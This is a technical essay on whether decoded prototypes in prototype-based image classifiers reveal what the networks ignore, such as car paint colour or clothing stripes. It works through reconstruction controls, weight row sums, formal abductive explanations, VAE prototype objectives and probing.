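Neither check shows whether the angle labels caused the loss. Training the same autoencoder without labels, using only the reconstruction term, could test this. In a similar comparison in 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on the features of an already trained AlexNet, then trained autoencoders of the same design whose encoders could also adapt to reconstruction. They used the difference in reconstruction quality to estimate how much image information training for classification discards.

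The autoencoder reproduced images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Its pictures from the later layers were also blurred, though much less than those from the classifier's features, so compression caused some of the blur and training for classification caused the rest. Even the autoencoder built on AlexNet's first layer had a fairly high error. The authors attribute this to the layer's coarse sampling of the image, and suggest that blurring slightly gave a lower loss than guessing the details.

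Training the car network again with the reconstruction term and R2, but still without labels, would separate the effect of the task from that of the clustering. If the cars kept their colours under reconstruction alone and lost them once R2 was added, the angle task could not be the cause. If they lost their colours only after the labels were added, Li and colleagues' interpretation would have much better support.

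The simplest control is to average the training images pixel by pixel, without a network. Averaging the 169 images at 30° produces a blurred car in an average colour. Averaging thousands of images of pullovers removes the stripes, because they fall in different places on different garments. These averages have both properties that Li and colleagues interpreted as signs of what their networks had learned. If a decoded car has the same colour as the pixel average for its angle, its colour alone is not evidence of learning.

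Dosovitskiy and Brox activated single output units of AlexNet, each of which stands for one class, and decoded the result. The picture for the apple unit looked more like an average of all the images in the class than like a stereotypical apple.

Sharp outlines can help distinguish a decoded prototype from a whole-class average, since averaging different car bodies blurs their edges. The clothing prototypes are unlikely to be whole-class averages, because *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* describes them as closer to random examples than to average ones. Their stripes more likely disappeared when the decoder averaged over garments with similar codes.

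### Features missing from a reconstruction

Reconstructions are better evidence that a feature is in the code than that it is absent. If a decoder reconstructs a red car and a blue copy of it in their correct colours, the code must contain the difference, because the decoder has no other source for it. A single correct colour is not enough, because the decoder can learn during training what colour things usually are. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly in this way, from descriptors that contained no colour.

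Vivid colours in a decoded prototype don't prove that the classifier's features encode colour. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to colour greyscale photos by predicting probabilities for 313 colours, with a loss that gives more weight to rare ones. People mistook its colours for the real ones in 32% of trials, compared with 21% for a version given the same greyscale input but trained with squared error.

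When a feature is missing from a reconstruction, the decoder may have failed to show it. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded the same AlexNet features with different losses. A decoder trained only on pixel error produced smooth pictures. Sharp edges and texture returned when the loss also compared the pictures' features and favored pictures that a second network classified as photographs.

With the new loss, the pixel error rose from 46% to 55%, where 100% is the average distance between two randomly chosen images. But when the sharper pictures were fed back into AlexNet, their features were closer to those of the originals, with an error of 48% instead of 79%. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new loss used AlexNet's own features. Still, the code clearly contained more than the smooth pictures had shown.

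More recent work has found the same with larger networks. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained new decoders for unchanged image encoders that many researchers believed had discarded low-level detail. They scored the results with rFID, which compares the statistics of a set of reconstructions with those of the originals, so lower is better. One encoder, DINOv2, scored 0.49, against 0.62 for a widely used autoencoder trained for reconstruction. With a smaller decoder, DINOv2 scored 0.58, so some of what was missing from the poorer reconstructions was due to decoder size. A decoder can also improve this score by inventing realistic detail, which makes the score weaker evidence about whether the encoder kept any particular stripe or colour.

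Results are mixed on how well such encoders preserve low-level detail. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that they contain it, and obtains better reconstructions by combining several of their last layers. However, detail that an earlier layer supplies may be missing from the final one. *DecQ* (2026) reports lost texture and shifted colours in reconstructions from unchanged encoders, and attributes them to the encoders' limited preservation of detail.

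In Li and colleagues' networks, the decoder is less likely to be at fault when a decoded car lacks its paint colour than when a decoded shirt lacks its stripes. The car decoder was trained together with its encoder, under a loss that strongly favoured the correct colour. But a clothing code could contain a number that indicates whether a shirt has stripes and not where they are. The classifier could use that number to identify the type of garment, while the picture with the lowest squared error would still be a plain grey shirt.

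## When prototypes of one colour imply decisions that ignore colour

Suppose the eleven car prototypes share a colour in the code and not only in the decoded pictures, perhaps because training drew them all towards the middle of the same range of paint colours. Whether the classifier then ignores colour depends on how the code combines colour with shape and how the weights combine the distances to the prototypes, neither of which the pictures show.

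### A shared term in every distance

In the simplest case the code splits into two lists of numbers, *z* = (*a*, *c*). The first list depends only on the car's shape and angle, and the second only on its paint. Every prototype splits in the same way, and all of them have the same colour part, so *p*<sub>j</sub> = (*a*<sub>j</sub>, *c̄*). A squared distance is a sum over the numbers in the code, which gives

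‖*z* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖² = ‖*a* − *a*<sub>j</sub>‖² + ‖*c* − *c̄*‖².

The last term is the same for every prototype. Call it *t*. The score of class *k* becomes

score<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>kj</sub> ‖*a* − *a*<sub>j</sub>‖² + *t* S<sub>k</sub>, where S<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>kj</sub>.

S<sub>k</sub> is the sum of row *k* of the weight matrix. The softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and the difference between two classes' scores is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Repainting the car therefore affects the probabilities only by shifting the log-odds of class *k* against class *l* by *t*(S<sub>k</sub> − S<sub>l</sub>). If all rows have the same sum, repainting leaves every probability unchanged.

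With one prototype per angle, *W* only flips the sign of each distance, so every row sums to −1 and this condition is met. The red car in the first example was at squared distance 1 from the 30° prototype and 3 from the 45° prototype. If painting it blue adds 0.5 to both, the distances become 1.5 and 3.5, and 30° is still about 7.4 times as probable as 45°.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used the same algebra for a different purpose. They expanded the negative squared distance into −‖*z*‖² + 2*p*<sub>k</sub>·*z* − ‖*p*<sub>k</sub>‖². The first term is the same for all classes, so it drops out of the softmax, leaving a linear model whose weights for class *k* are 2*p*<sub>k</sub>. If the prototypes share a colour part, the classes have identical weights on colour, so the colour terms cancel too.

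When the row sums differ, the decision depends on *t*, which measures how far the car's paint is from the prototypes' paint. In a one-number colour code with red at −1, blue at +1 and the prototypes at 0, red and blue cars both have *t* = 1, so swapping the two colours doesn't change the class probabilities. A car of the average colour has *t* = 0 and may get different probabilities. A recolouring test that only swapped red for blue would therefore miss the network's sensitivity to how unusual a paint is. If the paint is unusual enough, the network picks the class with the largest row sum at any angle.

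Equal row sums are enough only because the scores are weighted sums of plain squared distances. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) explains that ProtoPNet, the network that compares image patches, first converts each squared distance *d*² into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Suppose two classes have one prototype each, with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and an image lies at squared distances 0.1 and 0.5. The similarities are about 2.4 and 1.1, which makes the first class 3.7 times as probable as the second. Adding 1 to both squared distances leaves the first prototype nearer but reduces the similarities to 0.65 and 0.51, so the first class is only 1.15 times as probable.

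### Row sums in the trained networks

Li and colleagues let their networks learn *W*, and no term of the loss requires equal row sums. The weights they print for the digit network sum to −8.27 for class 0 and −3.51 for class 3. Adding 0.1 to all fifteen distances lowers the score for 0 by 0.83 and the score for 3 by 0.35, which moves the log-odds by 0.48 towards 3. If the network had rated an image 55 to 45 in favour of 0 over 3, this would change the rating to 43 to 57.

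These weights come from the digit network, not the car network. The digit images are grey, so a shared term would have to come from a feature other than colour that the fifteen prototypes have in common, such as stroke thickness. The effect also matters mainly for borderline images. For the test image of a 6 described earlier, the shared term would have to reach about 2.6 before another class overtook 6, but the image's largest distance from any prototype is only 1.69.

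The same sums for all three networks differ greatly:

| Network | Lowest row sum | Highest row sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −8.27 (class 0) | 0.16 (class 8) | 8.43 |
| Clothes | −13.39 (dress) | 4.00 (trousers) | 17.39 |
| Cars | 4.39 (0°) | 5.00 (30°) | 0.61 |

The car network's row sums are nearly equal, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion about colour better than the pictures do. The three networks have weights of different sizes, so each gap between row sums is best compared with the effect of a single distance in the same network. The largest gap is between 0° and 30°, where adding 1 to all eleven distances changes the log-odds by 0.61. Adding 1 only to a car's distance from the main 30° prototype changes them by 4.53, about seven times as much. The row sums of neighbouring angles, which are presumably the easiest to confuse, differ by at most 0.46.

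The row sums may be nearly equal because unusual paints are equally common at every angle. If these paints raised all the distances, unequal row sums would make the network favour some angles whenever the paint was unusual, which would increase the cross-entropy. Any other feature that varies between models and adds to all the distances would have the same effect, so the sums alone do not show that colour was responsible.

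Nearly equal sums do not guarantee a small effect either, because Li and colleagues do not report the distances for cars. The car code has 1,690 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and small differences in many of them can add up. If a vivid paint raised every squared distance by 3, the odds between 0° and 30° would change by a factor of about six.

For clothes, the sums support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the code records stripes separately from the outline and no prototype has stripes. A striped garment is then farther than a plain one from all fifteen prototypes. Adding 0.1 to every distance would multiply the odds of pullover against shirt by 2.7, because the row for pullover sums to −0.45 and the row for shirt to −10.30. For dresses against trousers, adding the same amount to every distance has slightly more effect than adding it only to the distance from one of the trouser prototypes.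 The network's decisions could therefore depend on stripes even though no clothing prototype has them. Stripes would affect those decisions by increasing the distance from every prototype, not by marking a particular garment.

### Prototypes that only look the same

The derivation assumes that the prototypes have exactly the same colour part. Cars that look identical in the decoded pictures may still differ slightly in the code. When *W* only flips the sign of each distance, there is a simple formula for the consequences. Let Δ = *f*(*T*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*) be the movement of the code when the car is repainted. The log-odds of class *k* against class *l* then change by

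2Δ·(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *p*<sub>l</sub>).

For any encoder, whether or not its code splits into colour and shape, repainting leaves all the probabilities unchanged exactly when the change in the code, Δ, is perpendicular to every difference between prototypes. In the split code, Δ is non-zero only in the colour part and the differences between prototypes are non-zero only in the shape part, so their dot products with Δ are zero.

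Suppose instead that 100 numbers in the code record paint colour, repainting a car changes each by 0.5, and two prototypes differ by 0.02 in each. Repainting then shifts the log-odds by 2 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. A difference of 0.02 per number could easily be too small to see once decoded. The formula uses the prototypes' codes directly, so it is unaffected by the decoder's tendency to give cars an average colour.

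### Codes that mix colour with shape

A code can split into colour and shape parts even if its individual numbers mix the two. It does so if repainting an object moves the code at right angles to every direction in which changing the object's shape or angle moves it. Rotating the axes then gives one list of numbers for colour and another for shape and angle, without changing any distances.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives conditions under which a code must have this structure. The paper considers images that combine several concepts, such as an object and its colour, and linear classifiers that learn each concept from only some of the combinations. The classifiers must identify every concept correctly in all combinations, including unseen ones, and give the same probabilities whichever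 valid training set they learned from. If each concept has two values and the classifiers undergo standard training with a cross-entropy loss, the code must then be a sum of one part per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be perpendicular.

The researchers found that several families of large image encoders have this structure only partly, and that encoders with more of it did better on unseen combinations. Their theorem does not imply that Li and colleagues' car code has this structure, because the car network only had to identify the angle.

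Colour and angle may also interact in the car code, because paint covers different parts of the picture in side and front views. The code has separate numbers for each position, so repainting the car probably changes different numbers at different angles.

An example with two pixels shows what can go wrong. The background has brightness 0.5. A car fills the left pixel in class A and the right pixel in class B, and it is either dark (0) or bright (0.8). To keep everything visible, let the encoder and decoder copy their input, so the code is the image itself. There are four images:

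- dark A, (0, 0.5), and bright A, (0.8, 0.5)
- dark B, (0.5, 0), and bright B, (0.5, 0.8)

If the prototype of each class is its mean, the prototypes are (0.4, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 0.4) for B. Both decode to a car of the same grey, 0.4, and differ only in where the car is. An observer who reasoned as Li and colleagues did would conclude that brightness was unimportant to how the network determined the position.

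| Image | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark A | 0.16 | 0.26 | A (correct) |
| Bright A | 0.16 | 0.10 | B (wrong) |
| Dark B | 0.26 | 0.16 | B (correct) |
| Bright B | 0.10 | 0.16 | A (wrong) |

Brightness alone determines whether the network is right. This happens because the difference between the prototypes, (−0.1, 0.1), is not perpendicular to (0.8, 0), the change in a dark A car's code when the car is repainted bright. The weights don't cause it, since both rows sum to −1. The formula gives a shift of 2 × (−0.08) = −0.16, which equals the change in the log-odds from 0.10 to −0.06. The shift is small only because the distances are small. With weights of −100 instead of −1, the probability of the correct class would be above 99.9% for the dark cars and about 0.2% for the bright ones.

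The average car is slightly darker than the background, so the prototypes represent "a darker patch on the left" and "a darker patch on the right". The classifier picks the side with the darker pixel, which is correct for any car darker than the background value of 0.5 and wrong for any brighter car. So even when every prototype has the same average colour, that colour's contrast with the background can indicate position.

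With this encoder, training could not have replaced the class means with prototypes that classify all four images correctly. Whatever the prototypes and weights, the difference between the two scores has the form *s*‖*z*‖² + *w*·*z* + *b*. Suppose we average this difference over the two A cars, with weight 3/8 on the dark one and 5/8 on the bright one, and do the same for the two B cars. The two averages are equal, because both pairs have the same weighted mean image, (0.5, 0.5), and the same weighted mean of ‖*z*‖², 0.65. But if all four images were classified correctly, the difference would be positive for both A cars and negative for both B cars, so the averages could not be equal. Adding more prototypes does not help, because the difference keeps the same form.

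The network classifies all four images correctly if we change its encoder to record how much each pixel's value differs from the background, (|*x*₁ − 0.5|, |*x*₂ − 0.5|), and put the prototypes at (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). The A cars then get the codes (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0), and the B cars get the same pairs reversed. The probabilities still depend on brightness, since the log-odds for the correct class are 0.40 for the dark cars and 0.24 for the bright ones.

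The car network's accuracy of 93.5% suggests that its encoder overcomes this problem for most of the paints in the test set, so the two-pixel network is not a model of how the car network behaves. It still shows that a network with prototypes of one colour can make decisions that depend on colour. Such a network would also be easy to detect, because the real code nearest to each prototype belongs to a bright car of the other class. The squared distance between the prototype and that code is 0.10, about a sixth of the squared distance between a dark and a bright car in the same position. An R1 that large relative to the effect of repainting would be a warning that the prototypes lie between colours.

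### Conditions that guarantee a prediction

The argument about row sums is an example of a more general one, in which some facts about the code guarantee the predicted class whatever the rest of the code contains. When the code is split, the prototypes share a colour and the row sums are equal, the shape part is enough to determine the predicted angle. Since 2025, formal work on prototype networks has looked for such sufficient conditions in trained classifiers.

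Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's code from which the network's prediction follows. If *v* is the image, *k* its predicted class and φ the condition that the facts express, then

for every image *x*, φ(*f*(*x*), *f*(*v*)) implies that the network assigns *x* to class *k*.

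The facts are usually similarities to particular prototypes. ProtoPNet's explanations list the prototypes with the highest similarity scores, typically ten, and the reader has to assume that these account for the decision. With the definition, the reader can check that assumption.

Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and its weights are as follows:

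| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns give each image's similarity to the prototypes. The most similar prototype does not determine the class. Both images are most similar to the royal beak prototype, with a similarity of 8, but the network predicts a royal penguin for the first (115 for royal, 47 for emperor) and an emperor penguin for the second (137 for emperor, 115 for royal). "It has a royal beak" is therefore not enough to explain the first prediction, even though that prototype has by far the highest similarity.

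To find an explanation that guarantees the prediction, the simplest of the paper's algorithms lists prototypes from most to least similar and checks the worst case after each one. Each unlisted similarity can lie anywhere between zero and the lowest listed value, and the algorithm sets it to whatever most favours the rival class. With only the royal beak listed, the other similarities can be as high as 8. The worst case is then 216 for emperor and 120 for royal, so the prediction is not guaranteed. Adding the next prototype, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits the remaining similarities to 3. The worst case becomes 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the weak evidence for emperor completes the guarantee.

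Trained networks usually need far longer lists. In *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, a workshop paper of October 2025, Soria, Chihani and colleagues tested a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes on photographs of 200 bird species. Guaranteeing a prediction took 427 similarity scores on average, 306 when the prediction was correct and 673 when it was wrong. The ten highest scores were never enough. The network was only 68% accurate, but their later paper found similar results with more accurate networks. Across seven datasets, the average list ranged from 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, the only average below ten, to 897 for small photographs in 100 classes. A bird classifier with 84% accuracy needed 239.

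These numbers depend partly on how the algorithm works. It lets every unlisted similarity take its worst value independently, although no real image may produce that combination. A list that fails the test therefore does not prove that some image has the same top prototypes and a different class, although the workshop paper concludes that it does. Soria and colleagues' other algorithms use the fact that an image's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from the others. This reduced the average explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 41.4 similarities to 8.7. For birds, however, this method needed more than 10,000 pairs of an image region and a prototype.

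The network's design also matters. In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues compared several kinds of prototype network on birds. ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes and PIP-Net only 18, with similar accuracy (83.9% and 82.7%). PIP-Net has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so only a few prototypes can affect any one class. The researchers conclude that such designs are better suited to formal guarantees. Even 18 is more than most explanations show, and the number varied widely between images.

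Naming the nearest prototypes would not explain how Li and colleagues' digit network decides either. If only the three nearest prototypes counted, class 0 would score almost eight points higher than class 6 for the test image of a 6.

A guarantee of this kind applies to an image of a repainted car only if the image's code still meets the listed conditions. The workshop paper adds that every such explanation assumes the encoder represents the image properly. If the encoder turns a change of paint into a change in the distances meant to measure shape, the code may no longer meet those conditions.

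## How training objectives change the prototypes learned from the same clothes

Li and colleagues' clothing prototypes have few stripes, collars or textures. Researchers have since trained several prototype networks with decoders on Fashion-MNIST. These networks have almost the same accuracy, but their prototypes look very different, so the clothes and the task are not enough to explain the lack of detail in Li and colleagues' prototypes.

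### Variational autoencoders

Three of these networks, ProtoVAE, PanVAE and ProtoGMVAE, are variational autoencoders. A variational encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, rather than a single value, and then draws the code at random from the normal distribution they define. The decoder has to redraw the image from any code drawn this way, so neighbouring codes decode to similar pictures. The loss also penalises the difference between this distribution and a chosen one, called the prior, which in the standard version is a normal distribution centred on zero.

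A prototype network can centre the prior on a prototype instead. For a prototype φ and a prior with a spread of 1, the penalty is

½ Σ<sub>i</sub> [(μ<sub>i</sub> − φ<sub>i</sub>)² + σ<sub>i</sub>² − 1 − ln σ<sub>i</sub>²].

The first part is half the squared distance between the image's mean code and the prototype. Minimising it pulls the two together, much as R1 and R2 do in Li and colleagues' network.

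### Where each objective puts the prototypes

ProtoVAE has ten prototypes for each class of clothing and encodes each image as 256 numbers. Its training penalty pulls each image's code towards all ten prototypes of its class, most strongly towards the most similar ones, whereas R2 involves only the nearest prototype. If each image is about equally similar to all ten, they pull about equally hard, and ProtoVAE's penalty is lowest when every prototype is near the mean code of the class.

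A second term keeps the prototypes apart. It subtracts the mean of the ten prototypes from each of them and penalises the resulting vectors unless they have unit length and are at right angles. When this term is at its minimum, any two prototypes of a class are √2 apart, however widely the codes of that class are spread. *Pantypes* (Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2024) reports that training usually reaches this minimum early and that the prototypes can still occupy only a small region. Multiplying the term's weight by 100 made little difference to the variety of the decoded trainers, bags and ankle boots.

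PanVAE is ProtoVAE with a different second term. For each class, the new term is 1/*V*, where *V* is the volume of the box whose edges run from the origin to that class's prototypes. Two prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, so the penalty is 1. Moving them to (3, 0) and (0, 3) reduces the penalty to 1/9, whereas the same move would raise ProtoVAE's term from its minimum of 1 to 65. The volume term therefore pushes prototypes outwards, and only the pull of the images' codes limits how far they move.

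Some prototypes end up far from any image. Kjærsgaard and colleagues suggest removing any prototype that is never the most similar one to a training image. To measure how much of a class the prototypes represent, they took the 100 images nearest to each of five bag prototypes and drew an outline around them on a two-dimensional map of the codes. The outline covered 77% of the class's area for PanVAE and 33% for ProtoVAE, although such maps distort distances.

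Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, use a mixture of normal distributions as the prior. Each of the *K* components has its own learned centre and spread, and the decoded centres are the prototypes. The encoder produces two outputs: a code *z* for reconstruction, and a list *y* of the probabilities that the image belongs to each component. The loss for one image is

Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>(E<sub>k</sub> + D<sub>k</sub>) + Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub> ln(K y<sub>k</sub>).

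E<sub>k</sub> is the reconstruction error if the image belongs to component *k*, and D<sub>k</sub> is the penalty for the difference between the image's cloud and that component. The last sum discourages the encoder from putting all the probability on one component. If the encoder still gives one component most of the probability, that component pulls the image's code most strongly, and its centre moves towards the images it represents.

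Training starts without the classification layer and with no component assigned to a class, so the components first group the images by appearance. A linear layer then learns to turn *y* into class scores, and its weights show which class each prototype mainly represents. On the clothes, the network used only six of its 100 prototypes for trousers, which vary little, and more for varied classes such as dresses.

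### Nearly equal accuracy, different pictures

Blanchard and colleagues trained all three networks on Fashion-MNIST with 100 prototypes each:

| Network | Accuracy | Variance between prototypes of a class | Distance from images to their prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE | 91.9% | 0.0448 | 0.0076 |
| PanVAE | 91.7% | 0.0659 | 0.0071 |
| ProtoGMVAE | 91.6% | 0.0791 | 0.0023 |

The most accurate model correctly classifies about 30 more of the 10,000 test images than the least accurate. The models' ranking is also uncertain, since Kjærsgaard and colleagues measured accuracies of 92.2% for PanVAE and 91.6% for ProtoVAE.

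ProtoVAE, ProtoGMVAE and PanVAE learn different prototypes from the same clothes. Blanchard and colleagues describe ProtoVAE's sandal prototypes as looking like an average of the sandal images. ProtoGMVAE's range from flip-flops to heeled sandals, and its T-shirt prototypes range from dark to bright. Some of PanVAE's prototypes lie at the edges of their class and represent very few images.

*ProtoVAE* describes its own sandal prototypes more favourably, saying that they include both heels and flats. It treats the blur as a sign that each prototype represents the true mean of part of a class. The two descriptions are compatible, because a prototype can be an average of the heeled sandals alone.

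Both measurements in the table compare decoded pictures, because the networks' codes have different sizes and structures. Blanchard and colleagues calculated the variance between the decoded prototypes of each class, then averaged it over classes. For the distance, they matched each image to one prototype and took the mean squared difference between their pixels. For ProtoVAE and PanVAE they chose the prototype whose code was nearest the image's, and for ProtoGMVAE the component with the highest probability. ProtoGMVAE's variance is 77% higher than ProtoVAE's, and its distance is less than a third of ProtoVAE's.

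Pixel variance rises with differences in shade, shape or noise. On photographs of house numbers, some of PanVAE's prototypes were pure noise, and they raised its variance from 0.0022 to 0.0265. The supplement to *ProtoGMVAE* therefore repeats the PanVAE measurements with a rule that removes unused prototypes during training. On the clothes, the variance fell slightly, to 0.0638, and the prototypes' distance from the images rose to 0.0091. PanVAE's prototypes were still more varied than ProtoVAE's, but no longer closer to the images.

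### What uniform shade says about the decisions

Suppose four T-shirts have brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each of two prototypes decodes to the mean of two shirts. If the network groups the shirts by shade, the prototypes have brightness 0.3 and 0.7. If the 0.2 and 0.8 shirts have long sleeves and the other two have short ones, grouping by sleeve length instead gives two prototypes of brightness 0.5. Both pairs might work equally well for recognising T-shirts, so the equal brightness of the second pair could result from how the objective groups the images.

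In ProtoGMVAE, the variety of the prototypes can change without affecting any decision, because the network doesn't use the reconstruction code *z* to classify. It computes the score for class *c* as Σ<sub>k</sub> H<sub>ck</sub> y<sub>k</sub>, where *H* contains the weights of the linear layer. Blanchard and colleagues separated reconstruction from classification because similar images can belong to different classes.

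If one component represents all T-shirts and decodes to a mid-grey shirt, we could replace it with a dark component and a bright one that split its probability and each keep its weights. A dark shirt that had a probability of 0.9 for the grey component might now have 0.8 for the dark one and 0.1 for the bright one. The total is still 0.9, so the shirt's class scores don't change, and the same is true for every other image. The prototypes now differ in shade, but the classifier is as sensitive to shade as before.

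That sensitivity could be high or low. If the encoder gave the original grey component a probability of 0.9 for dark shirts and 0.5 for bright ones, the decisions would depend on shade even with only one T-shirt prototype. Prototypes ranging from dark to bright therefore don't prove that the classifier uses shade.

Unlike the networks in this thought experiment, the three real networks differ in more than their pictures. ProtoVAE draws all images of a class towards the same set of prototypes, which may bring the codes of dark and bright shirts closer together, so its decisions might really be less sensitive to shade than ProtoGMVAE's. None of the three papers reports changing the shade of a garment and measuring the effect on the predicted probabilities.

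Kjærsgaard and colleagues also compared ProtoVAE and PanVAE on photographs of faces, and found that the change of objective altered which faces the network got wrong but hardly affected overall accuracy. ProtoVAE was 95.1% accurate overall and PanVAE 95.4%. PanVAE was more accurate for Black women, at 94.9% against 91.7%, while ProtoVAE was more accurate for White men, at 96.4% against 95.2%.

The clothing results thus weaken the case that a network with uniform prototypes ignores shade when it classifies, but they don't show that any particular network is sensitive to shade. More varied prototypes may also reduce accuracy on harder images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ProtoGMVAE scored 82.0% and ProtoVAE 84.6%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that their network has more trouble separating similar-looking categories because it arranges its codes by appearance.

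### Changing one setting at a time

Experiments that change a single setting of one design are easier to interpret. When ProtoVAE was trained without the term that keeps its prototypes apart, its digit prototypes collapsed, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%. The variety within each digit class had therefore contributed very little to accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues varied the number of ProtoGMVAE's clothing prototypes from 20 to 150. Accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 91.6%, even though 20 prototypes for ten classes can show little of the range of shades in each class.

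The weight of the reconstruction term also affects the decoded prototypes. The ProtoVAE paper varied it from 0.1 to 100 on a set of sketches, and the prototypes became sharper as it increased. At 100, the cats had clear outlines and whiskers. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 produced car prototypes in different colours and orientations.

*ProtoVAE*'s training procedure for CIFAR-10 randomly changes hue and saturation, which makes colour a poor clue to the class. The variety of colours in the prototypes still depended on how much the loss rewarded reconstruction. A larger weight increases the penalty for failing to reproduce a car's colour and makes the pull towards the prototypes relatively weaker. Retraining Li and colleagues' car network with several weights on *R* would show whether its single paint colour depends on the same balance.

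The supplement gives no accuracies for these runs, but it reports one related result for house numbers, using a larger encoder. The network scored 91.2% with a reconstruction weight of 10, compared with an average of 92.2% for the ordinary version. Making the pictures clearer may therefore slightly reduce accuracy.

Using more prototypes can also bring back variety. ProtoVAE reports that with three prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, the car prototypes were hard to recognize as cars. With twenty, the prototypes were less blurry and showed cars from more directions, because each prototype represented a narrower range of images and so averaged over fewer differences.

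Noise in the training images can make the choice of prior more important. *Pro-t-VAE* (2026) replaces the normal distributions in the mixture prior with Student's t distributions, which allow for more points far from the centre, so badly corrupted images have less influence on the prototypes. With heavy noise added to Fashion-MNIST, competing methods produced blurred prototypes, or several prototypes converged on the same shape and left some classes without one. The Student's t prior still produced distinguishable garments.

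### Images that the prototypes represent badly

A reader who sees only grey T-shirt prototypes cannot tell whether the class contains black and white shirts, or how the network treats them. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex set of data. They propose adding "criticisms", which are real examples of what the prototypes fail to capture. In their slides, they justify this by saying that people tend to over-generalise from typical examples.

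Their method, MMD-critic, chooses both prototypes and criticisms from the data. It uses a similarity function *k*, and for each image *x* it calculates

*f*(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to all the images) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes).

*f* is large and positive when the data contain many images like *x* but the prototypes contain few, and large and negative when the prototypes over-represent such images. The method selects as criticisms images for which *f* is far from zero, with an extra term that favours criticisms that differ from one another.

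Suppose there are 12 grey T-shirts, 5 white ones and 3 black ones, and the prototypes are two grey shirts and one white one. Let the similarity be 1 for two shirts of the same shade and 0 otherwise. Then *f* is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 for grey shirts, 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 for white ones and 0.15 − 0 = 0.15 for black ones. The first criticism is a black shirt. In an experiment with photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white picture. Kim and colleagues interpret this as picking out different colouring.

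They also ran a small pilot study in which people assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen examples. Criticisms slowed them from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. The study had only four participants, with large differences between them, so it is weak evidence that criticisms help. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a reading group on the paper, also raises the small number of subjects as a concern.

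Criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent poorly, so what they show about a classifier depends on the similarity function. If it compares pixels, brightly painted cars should rank high as criticisms of Li and colleagues' average-coloured prototypes, regardless of how the network uses colour. If it compares the network's codes, those cars should stand out for their paint only if the codes record it. Kim and colleagues list similarity functions derived from a model as future work for evaluating models. If both lists of criticisms were shown beside the decoded prototypes, with the predicted probabilities for each car, readers could see which colours the prototypes leave out and whether the network still recognises the angle of the listed cars.

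## Finding out whether colour and texture remain in the code

The uniform paint of the decoded cars does not show whether the car code records colour. Researchers can examine a code without decoded prototypes by training a small model, called a probe, to predict a feature such as paint colour from the code. They can also use inversion, which means generating many images that share a code and seeing which features vary among them.

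### Training a probe

To probe the car network, a researcher would freeze the encoder, compute the code of every car image and label each code with the car's colour. The researcher would then fit a simple classifier to some of these codes and measure its accuracy on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, so its score for each colour is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code.

The probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always predicting the most common colour. If 40% of the cars are white, always predicting white is right 40% of the time. The test cars also have to be different models from those used for fitting. Each model appears at eleven angles, so a probe tested on new views of the same cars could recognise a car by its shape and predict the colour it had during fitting.

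In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) probed five image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten typical colours, and took the same precaution of testing every probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data. Always predicting white, the most common colour, would have been right 14% of the time. On colour photographs, the probes were right 76% to 82% of the time at each encoder's best layer.

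The researchers then converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out their brightness. Probes still reached 40% to 44%, because the code indicated what kind of object was in the picture, and bananas, for example, are usually yellow. The researchers also tested greyscale versions of pictures showing objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. Probes could predict the typical colour of these objects, but did little better than the baseline at predicting the colour in the original picture.

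A probe could likewise predict a car's colour from its body shape if most sports cars in the data were red. Repainting each car in a random colour removes this clue. If the probe then did better than chance on unseen car models, the code would have to contain information about colour.

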